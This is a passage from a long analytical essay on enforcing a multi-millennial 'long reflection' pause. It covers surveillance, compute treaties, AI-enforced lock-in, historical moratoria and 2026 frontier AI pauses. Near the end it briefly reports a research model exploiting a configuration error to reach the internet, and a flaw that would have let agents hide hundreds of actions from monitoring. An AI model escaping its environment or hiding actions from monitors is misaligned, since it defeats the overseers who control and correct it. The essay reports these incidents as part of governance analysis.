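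It is weaker evidence about irreversible steps, since a mistake that had destroyed humanity would have left nobody to record it. The closest cases are probably ecological. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

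## Whether defectors can be stopped without locking in the future

A long reflection is hard to enforce safely. If enforcement is weak, somebody will probably break the pause eventually. But a government that could stop every unauthorised starship could probably also stop anyone who tried to remove it from power, and if it enforced the pause for thousands of years, it might decide the future itself.

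### The case for global policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for strong enforcement. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and balls in various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks people would have destroyed many cities if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

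Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

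Much stronger policing would deal with dangerous individuals. In what Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings in real time, and officers step in if something looks suspicious. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of annual global output. Global governance would deal with dangerous states. A global authority could order them to dismantle a weapon, and might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild that weapon.

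Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. It could be a world government, a dominant superpower, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. A singleton could protect a long reflection because no rival would be outside its control.

However, Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress activities that a very large supermajority (he mentions more than 99 per cent of the population) strongly condemns. Nearly everybody opposes releasing a plague, but fewer people would oppose settling another star, and their number should fall if reflection persuades some of them that some kinds of settlement are worthwhile. The policing would then be hardest to justify near the end of the pause, when the police might have had centuries to build up their power.

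Bostrom also doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. And if a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

### The danger of a single government

The economist Bryan Caplan studies that danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. He thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life. In a 2005 post for Econlib, he argues that such a state has to let its future leaders learn from freer countries or fall dangerously behind them, but what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer countries to keep up with, so it could shield its future leaders from outside influence. Caplan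 therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and he sees the main technological danger in anything that solves the succession problem.

A later post (Econlib, 2008) quotes his estimate from the chapter that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The estimate allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms. If the chance of a world government in that time were one in five, for example, his 5 per cent would imply a 25 per cent chance that it became totalitarian and lasted. He writes that people who call for the world to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

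*Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the Cato Institute, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving elsewhere. A long reflection would also lose the evidence that migration gives about which societies are better to live in.

*Stable totalitarianism* is less pessimistic, because a regime would have to get through several unlikely steps. It would first have to dominate a large part of the world, for example by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is reassuring about today's world, but less so about one that has already built a global authority to guard the pause, because a would-be tyrant would only need to capture that authority.

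A long reflection therefore has good reason to rely on something weaker than a world government if it can. There are at least five ways to stop or discourage defectors, and each has gaps.

### Controlling a scarce input

Authorities can try to stop defectors by controlling something they need and can't easily make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out such a scheme in unusual detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which Dai criticised for once hoping to build a safe superintelligence itself. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

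The scheme depends on the specialised chips used to train AI. They are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading system. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the equipment in a monitored facility.

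These limits would soon fail if people kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, one H100 could do more than 16 can now. They therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They would allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but a technical body could change what the ban covers unless either of the two leading governments vetoed the change.

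A ban on interstellar travel would face a similar problem as energy use grew. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's two fission probes would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in three years. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year for a thousand years, it would be about 400 million times as high as today. A group with one part in 100 million of the supply could then collect enough energy for the launch in nine months. The authorities would have to monitor smaller and smaller users or else stop the growth, and stopping it would turn a selective pause into a broad one.

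Controlling an input works best early, while the input is scarce. It does little to stop people who already have a hidden supply or find a way to do without the input. It could also create a permanent monopoly over energy or computing, which people need for almost everything else.

### Detecting defectors in time

Detecting defectors requires access to equipment and people. The draft relies on intelligence agencies, customs records, electricity use and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would then check the chips in person, because owners could probably get around current remote monitoring. Officials would also interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. But millions of people already know the basics, and a long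 pause would give them time to learn more.

Inspectors have to find a starship before it leaves, because a probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light almost keeps up with the light from its launch. An observer one light hour away, a little beyond Jupiter's orbit, would see the launch only about 36 seconds before the probe passed.

The time a defector needs to prepare therefore matters a great deal. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret project, a one-year project has an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, while a ten-year project has only an 11 per cent chance. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing chips, so a government that broke it might move quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of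 the chips in the meantime.

Even an 11 per cent chance of escape is far too high for a long reflection. Suppose somebody starts a secret ten-year project once a century. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 100 projects over 10,000 years, inspectors could miss only about one in 950. They would need roughly a 50 per cent chance of discovering each project in every year it ran. If the projects took only one year, they would need a 99.9 per cent chance.

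Detection also can't stop anyone who breaks the rules openly. And officials who know where every expert works and what they are studying could use that information against political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their scheme, but they argue that a race would be worse because it might put superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This is a fair reply for an agreement that lasts a few decades, but it is less convincing for a system that lasts thousands of years, since every new government would have a chance to abuse it.

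### Punishing defectors

Under the draft, countries would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go further if these fail. The draft also suggests that the parties might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Someone would have to be strong enough to carry out these threats.

Even a credible threat would mainly deter selfish defectors, and it might make frightened ones move faster. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible future in which countries use sabotage and the threat of it to slow one another's AI projects. They think this future carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and that the world can avoid such a risk only if it is able to halt dangerous AI development.

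Punishing a defector after a successful launch also would not bring the probes back. If retaliation would start a war, the other countries might prefer not to retaliate, and a defector who expected this could ignore their threats. Those countries could make the threat more credible by letting machines retaliate automatically, but then nobody could show mercy or correct a false alarm. A more ordinary solution is for one power to become strong enough to punish others with little harm to itself, but that power might then keep its position forever.

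### Dividing the prize in advance

Countries could instead reduce the reward for going first by agreeing who will get what. They would have to decide who is entitled to a share and how large each share should be, and then persuade everyone that the others would respect the agreement.

The shares would be hard to set. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider how countries in a joint AI project should vote. They argue against giving every person one vote, because a country could seize power by rapidly creating digital citizens, or by raising enormous numbers of children with artificial wombs and robots. They prefer to give each country a fixed number of votes, based partly on its size, but admit that these numbers could become very disproportionate as populations changed. Fixed shares of the galaxy would have the same weakness, and would matter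 for much longer.

An agreed division does little to stop people who reject their share, want everything, or belong to groups formed after the agreement. It also settles one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on, perhaps permanently if territory in space is easier to defend than to attack.

A partial division might avoid most of this. Suppose 20 blocs agreed to divide evenly just one in every thousand of the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach. Each bloc would still receive about 200,000 galaxies, more than enough for anyone who mainly wanted safety, comfort or independence, and people could decide what to do with the rest after reflecting. But defectors who valued every extra galaxy equally would still have much to gain by taking the undivided galaxies.

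### Guaranteeing likely defectors a share

The groups most likely to defect could be guaranteed some benefit whatever happened. Forethought recommends this for countries left out of a joint AI project, because they might otherwise steal the technology, take shortcuts on safety, or attack. MacAskill and Hadshar would offer them major benefits and credible assurances that the project would respect their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI researchers, who might lose their jobs under the treaty. Governments could pay them to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

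A guarantee may be the best way to calm frightened defectors, but someone must be able to enforce it against whoever breaks the pause. If dangerous groups receive better terms than harmless ones, others have a reason to become dangerous. Governments can limit that incentive by making everyone the same offer. Even then, a guarantee could give a cruel regime a permanent territory in which to mistreat its people.

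Several of these methods complement one another. A guaranteed share can reassure weak groups, control over energy or launchers can delay strong ones, and slow preparations give inspectors more time. This combination might hold for decades, or perhaps a few centuries, without a world government. Over thousands of years, though, people would need a way to make promises and rules outlast the governments that made them.

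### Treaties enforced by AI

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill explains how AI could make rules last that long. His argument draws on *AGI and lock-in* and begins with a country or alliance that dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution.

The rulers first train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. They then put the system in charge, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the system about unclear cases. The robots also stop anyone from building robots that don't obey the constitution. The rulers store copies of the system in several places so that no single attack can destroy it.

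The system's goals might change as it learned, so the rulers would also keep the original version and reload it from time to time to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had to interpret the US Constitution.

Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need to verify that all the military and police systems on both sides would obey it, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. If both could verify this, neither would have to trust the other's future leaders. The treaty could ban unauthorised launches and protect each country's share, even after both governments had changed many times.

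Human rulers might last too. MacAskill imagines Stalin living forever as a digital copy, with further copies in every important post. Rulers who chose to die could design successors who shared their values. They might also design the whole population to approve of the regime, and would then not need to watch anyone because nobody would want to rebel. These technologies would solve the succession problem that Caplan thinks makes totalitarian rule fragile.

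They would also make a pause much easier to maintain. A stored copy could stop officials from gradually weakening the rules. Guardians who never died could remember why people had agreed to wait, and citizens designed to dislike space travel would not defect. But the stored copy could also stop later generations from reinterpreting the rules after learning something important. The guardians might not want to give up their positions, and the citizens could hardly judge fairly whether it was time to leave.

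An AI-enforced treaty does not have to be permanent. MacAskill notes that people could preserve a procedure for changing their values, and that such treaties could expire. A system could enforce a pause for 300 years and then switch itself off. But people would have to decide how the treaty would end before they had done the reflecting. If they told the system to wait until humanity was "morally ready", it would have to interpret that phrase, and the original version would interpret it as its makers had.

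Timing is also a problem. Ord wants the long reflection to come before superintelligence, so a system powerful enough to guard the pause might be one of the things people had agreed not to build. And if engineers could not reliably give such a system the goals they intended, using it as a guard could cause the catastrophe people were trying to avoid.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all this technology at first. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably keep power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because a short hold on power can grow into a permanent one. The point of no return might come well before anyone could build institutions that last forever.

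Invented numbers can illustrate how much the lengthening periods matter. Suppose the leaders have a 90 per cent chance of surviving their first ten years. The table compares three versions of what happens next.

| Years in power | Every period lasts 10 years, with a 10% risk | Periods double in length, each with a 10% risk | Periods double, and the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
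| 630 | 0.1% | 53% | 82% |
| 10,230 | Practically zero | 35% | 81% |

In the last column, the leaders have about an 81 per cent chance of staying in power forever, although their power was initially secure for only a decade. The table leaves out rivals, who might notice and resist. MacAskill's story is therefore most plausible under a world government or where one country is far stronger than the rest.

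The people running a long reflection could follow the same path with good intentions. They might begin with a small inspectorate, use surveillance to prevent a real attack, and then shut down a political movement that wanted to end the pause too soon. Each step would make the pause safer and the next step easier to take. MacAskill also notes that rulers can come to control more things over time. A world that starts by enforcing a few minimal moral rules could end up enforcing many more.

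This creates a conflict that better technology can't fully remove. For a pause to last 10,000 years, the risk of failure must become very small, as in the table's last column. But a system that can survive almost any attempt to break it may also survive a legitimate attempt to end it. Whether it does depends largely on the rules for ending it and on whether anyone can make the enforcers follow them.

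### Narrow powers

One precaution is to give the enforcers as little to control as possible. Forethought's work on international AI projects takes this approach. MacAskill suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting and ethical deliberation. He isn't sure developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones.

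Narrow powers to enforce a ban on space settlement might allow inspections of launchers and large energy stores but not of homes, books or conversations. These limits would make the enforcers less useful to a tyrant, but they would leave gaps if defectors found smaller or cheaper ways to launch. The enforcers would then ask for more power. The rules could require public approval for each expansion, instead of letting a technical body extend its own list of what it may inspect.

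### Expiry dates

Temporary institutions are another option. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build human-level AI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project might quickly develop superintelligence, disarm its rivals and take control of resources in space. They therefore recommend that a group of democracies run the project under interim rules, with a binding agreement to negotiate new ones after a fixed number of years. They present these recommendations as weakly held suggestions in unfinished work.

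Their precedent is Intelsat, but the managers of a satellite project could not have overpowered the governments that created it. A project with superintelligence might be able to, and could then ignore its expiry date. The date would bind only if people outside the project had enough power to enforce it, or if the project's AI systems were built to stop obeying its leaders when their term ended. The second option would use the same technology that could make lock-in possible, but to guarantee a change of government.

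A much shorter pause avoids most of this. In the same series, MacAskill proposes a global convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would promise in advance to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month. Other countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to help draft treaties on subjects such as new weapons, the rights of digital minds and ownership of resources in space.

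The proposal assumes that the United States would be more than a month ahead, so a defector couldn't overtake it during the pause. This cleverly reduces the need for enforcement, but it wouldn't work for a long reflection, because no country can count on a thousand-year lead. The convention could extend the pause if delegates needed more time, and it could delay the use of space resources to allow more reflection on how to use them. MacAskill recognises that the United States might soon become powerful enough to ignore the delegates' agreement, although he thinks it might choose to comply.

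### Divided control

Rival powers can watch both the enforcers and one another. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would each check compliance independently, and either could veto decisions by the technical body. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a project run by several governments because, if one became authoritarian, the others could resist.

If control is divided among rivals, they may act too slowly or fall out. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours at least a short-term monopoly on developing human-level AI, because a developer without close competitors would be able to slow down or pause for a few months. But Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* warns that more centralised development could lead to concentration and abuse of power. People planning a long reflection would face the same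 trade-off for much longer.

Vetoes can also make a pause hard to end. Under the draft, the two governments' council can act only if both agree, so either one could block a looser limit on AI training. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in making AI systems safe and broad agreement that the methods work, but they leave the details open. If the governments disagreed about whether those conditions had been met, the limits would stay in place. This is a small version of Hanson's worry about vetoes. Letting either government end the pause alone would avoid the problem, but it would give each a legal right to defect.

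### Making the pause easier to end than to extend

People could vote regularly on whether to continue the pause, and make continuing it harder than ending it. But the pause might then end too early. Suppose people vote every 20 years, and on average 75 per cent want to continue. Support varies independently from one vote to the next, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The table shows how three invented voting rules would work while support remains high and after average support falls to 40 per cent.

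| Voting rule | Chance of lasting 1,000 years while support averages 75% | Likely end after support falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The pause ends unless two-thirds vote to extend it | 9% | The next vote |
| The pause ends unless a majority votes to extend it | Over 99.9% | The next vote |
| The pause continues unless two-thirds vote to end it | Practically certain | After about 220 years on average |

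A simple majority does best here, but real opinion is less orderly. A war or a very persuasive movement could push support below half for a single vote, and once ships had left, nobody could reverse the result. Wrongly ending the pause may therefore be permanent, while voters who wrongly extend it can correct the mistake 20 years later, as long as their votes still count.

One remedy is to require a second vote before the pause can end. Under the strictest rule, which requires two-thirds support to extend the pause, it would then end only if two votes in a row fell short. This would raise the pause's chance of lasting 1,000 years from 9 per cent to about 90 per cent, although the improvement would be smaller if low support tended to persist from one vote to the next. If people really wanted the pause to end, the second vote would delay that by only 20 years.

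Those 20 years would also be dangerous because everyone would know after the first vote that the pause might soon end, which would give each group a reason to prepare its ships. A frightened group might leave before the second vote. The inspectors would therefore need to be strongest just before they were due to give up their powers.

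## What past moratoria show about defection

People have never tried a pause as long as the long reflection, but they have tried many smaller ones, and somebody has usually defected. Seven come fairly close. In six, people gave up a few activities, as they would in a selective pause. The seventh, Japan's seclusion under the Tokugawa shoguns, restricted a whole country's dealings with the outside world and was more like a broad pause.

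### A pause that ended by agreement

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

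The letter also called for a conference to decide what to do next. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The pause had lasted seven months, and historians know of nobody who broke it.

Several things helped the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments hold. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders mostly knew one another, and a scientist who ignored the letter calling for the moratorium would have risked losing funding and reputation. The scientists also gave up little by waiting a few months. And they could test whether the bacteria were dangerous, which gave them a way to decide when to resume. People in a long reflection would be trying to settle moral questions, for which no such test exists.

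The first well-known violation came after the pause, when there was more to gain. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for insulin, a very valuable drug. The team used a ring of bacterial DNA that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. The scientists later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public learned of the violation months later from a reporter at the journal *Science*.

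### Open defection

Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took part in the nuclear test moratorium, which began in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had signed nothing that required them to stop testing, and in December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it would give notice before testing again. France had not joined the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

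In July 1961, as a crisis over Berlin grew, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans and damage the negotiations, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest explosion people have ever made.

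The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but took until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for tests that might never happen. So the side that planned to break the pause could prepare in secret, while the other lost some of its readiness.

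Even after this pause failed, the three governments signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could accept it partly because it still let them test underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Whaling countries defected more quietly because the rules allowed it. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season, but the decision did not bind any member that objected in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru soon withdrew its objection. The United States pressed Japan to do the same by threatening to take away its right to fish in American waters. Japan withdrew its objection but lost those fishing rights anyway within a few years, so the United States could no longer use that threat.

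Japan then gave its whalers permits to kill whales for research and let them sell the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had resumed in 1993 under its objection to the moratorium, and Iceland followed in 2006.

Even so, catches fell from tens of thousands of whales a year in the 1960s to one or two thousand, and several populations recovered. By then vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil, and few people ate much whale meat. A whaling moratorium can still save most of the whales despite a handful of defectors, but that many may be enough to make a ban on settling the galaxy fail completely.

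### Secret defection

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It was also the treaty's worst violator. The convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to do civilian research and concealed much of an enormous weapons programme.

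In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official explanation plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the ban began.

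The programme had therefore run for 14 years under the treaty before a senior insider exposed it. If a secret project has an even chance of staying hidden for that long, its chance of exposure is about 5 per cent each year. One case is far too few to estimate the real figure, but inspectors of a long reflection would need a much higher yearly chance of exposing a secret project.

Fear may have helped keep the programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly running one too, although the United States had given up biological weapons in 1969. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. Earlier visits might have reassured people like him, but not generals who wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

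Another secret violation was discovered much sooner. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries were supposed to stop nearly all production of one of them, CFC-11, by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012.

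Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

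Monitoring stations detected the violation from gas that drifted to them, so nobody had to enter a factory. But the finding was published more than five years after the extra emissions began, and there were too few stations to locate the rest of the increase. The delay slightly slowed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas a five-year delay in noticing a defector's starship would be much more serious.

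### One laboratory

The organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing said it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. No treaty backed this norm, but Chinese guidelines also forbade the practice. Thousands of laboratories had the tools to edit genes.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead within three years. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and altered a gene in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018. A journalist found the trial in a public registry that November, just before He planned to announce it. Several foreign scientists already knew about the project, but none had publicly raised concerns.

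He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration for creating gene-edited babies. Scientists condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. For years afterwards nobody else announced a similar birth, so the norm recovered, even though a third child had been born from his experiment.

This is the clearest example of the unilateralist's curse of the seven cases, because one optimist was enough to break the moratorium. Punishing him may have discouraged imitators, but it could not undo what he had done.

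### An outside power

Between 1633 and 1639 Japan's government banned its people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it feared. It soon confined Dutch traders to a small artificial island at Nagasaki, and it limited the size of Japanese ships. Some trade continued with China and Korea. When Portuguese envoys came in 1640 to ask to resume trade, the government executed 61 of them.

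The policy lasted more than 200 years, by far the longest of the seven cases, and it became harder to question over time. The first shoguns had made their rules piecemeal, for immediate political reasons. The Japanese word for the closed country, *sakoku*, dates only from 1801, and around that time officials were telling Russian visitors that ancestral law forbade a change. This supports Hanson's worry that people raised inside a pause come to treat it as proper, whatever its original purpose.

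Japan's rulers could control their own subjects but not foreign navies. The Dutch warned them that an American expedition was coming, and in July 1853 Matthew Perry arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The government had no fleet that could resist him. Within months it lifted the ban on building large ships, and in 1854 it signed a treaty opening two ports. The shogunate collapsed in 1868. A worldwide pause would face no such outside power unless some people had already settled beyond the reach of its enforcers.

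| Pause | First known defector | How others found out | How long it held | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None | – | Seven months | Work resumed under safety rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Soviet Union, though France tested in 1960 from outside | Public announcement | Just under three years | American tests, then a narrower treaty in 1963 |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Soviet Union | A leak, then an insider who fled | Never fully | Admission in 1992, with the ban still in force |
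| Commercial whaling, from 1985–86 | Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union | Formal objections | Never fully | Much smaller catches |
| CFC-11, worldwide from 2010 | Factories, many in eastern China | Measurements of the air | About two years | Emissions fell again by 2019 |
| Gene-edited babies, from 2015 | He Jiankui | A journalist and his own announcement | Three years | Prison and stricter law |
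| Japan's seclusion, from 1639 | United States | Warships arrived | More than 200 years | Open ports and the fall of the government |

### Frontier AI in 2026

The developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time, are now arguing about whether to slow down together. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that studying the dangers of AI on the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

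By 2026 the companies were much more worried, but also more reluctant to stop alone. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise, and under its new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. Its rules let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

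An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. In August the race seemed to slow. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that the companies had no formal agreement to do this.

OpenAI and Anthropic did make separate safety stops. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, outside testers then told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and restarted on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes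 frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Anthropic then delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks if its rivals did not pause.

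These halts resemble Berg's decision to postpone his own experiment more than the pause that followed. Each company decided when to stop and when it was ready to continue, without any commitment from its rivals. The halts were also partial. Smaller research projects continued during Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company released new models in November.

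A coordinated pause would require competitors to hold back together. In September, Amodei proposed a weaker plan. Independent evaluators would first work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

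Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. The suspicion had some basis, because China would be agreeing to restraint meant to preserve its rival's lead. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and make sure that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

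In November Amodei asked Congress for a law, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If he wouldn't, better enforcement alone would not persuade him to support one.

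His proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A law may have better prospects in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may still resist.

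A law would also remove the risk that a court treats an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

The companies also can't easily see what the others are doing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states that the September halt had a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This resembles an assurance game, in which an actor might hold back if confident that the others would too. Outsiders know even less. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. It concedes that the company had already disclosed the delay to investors in a prospectus, where a false statement would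 carry legal risk.

Embedded evaluators could help, though Zvi thinks the companies have not given them all the access they promised. In an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, outside evaluators found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI has also begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for shared limits. This is a much weaker check than air samples are for CFC-11, because the companies calculate perplexity in different ways and each measures its own models.

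### What made defection less likely or less harmful

Cheating is harder to hide when violations are visible. Air measurements exposed the CFC-11 factories, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years. Under the rules that preceded the whaling moratorium, Soviet fleets illegally killed about 180,000 whales between 1948 and 1973, and outsiders learned the full scale only when former Soviet scientists released the true records in the 1990s. Most of the cheating stopped after countries began putting international observers on one another's ships in 1972. But visibility doesn't stop those willing to defect openly, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

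Having only a few capable actors seems to help a moratorium less than one might expect. It made the DNA pause easier to organise, and it makes an agreement on AI more feasible than it would be with hundreds of leading companies. But the nuclear moratorium had only three participants and still broke in under three years. A small group can monitor its members more easily, but it is also more likely to consist of direct rivals who each have much to gain by defecting.

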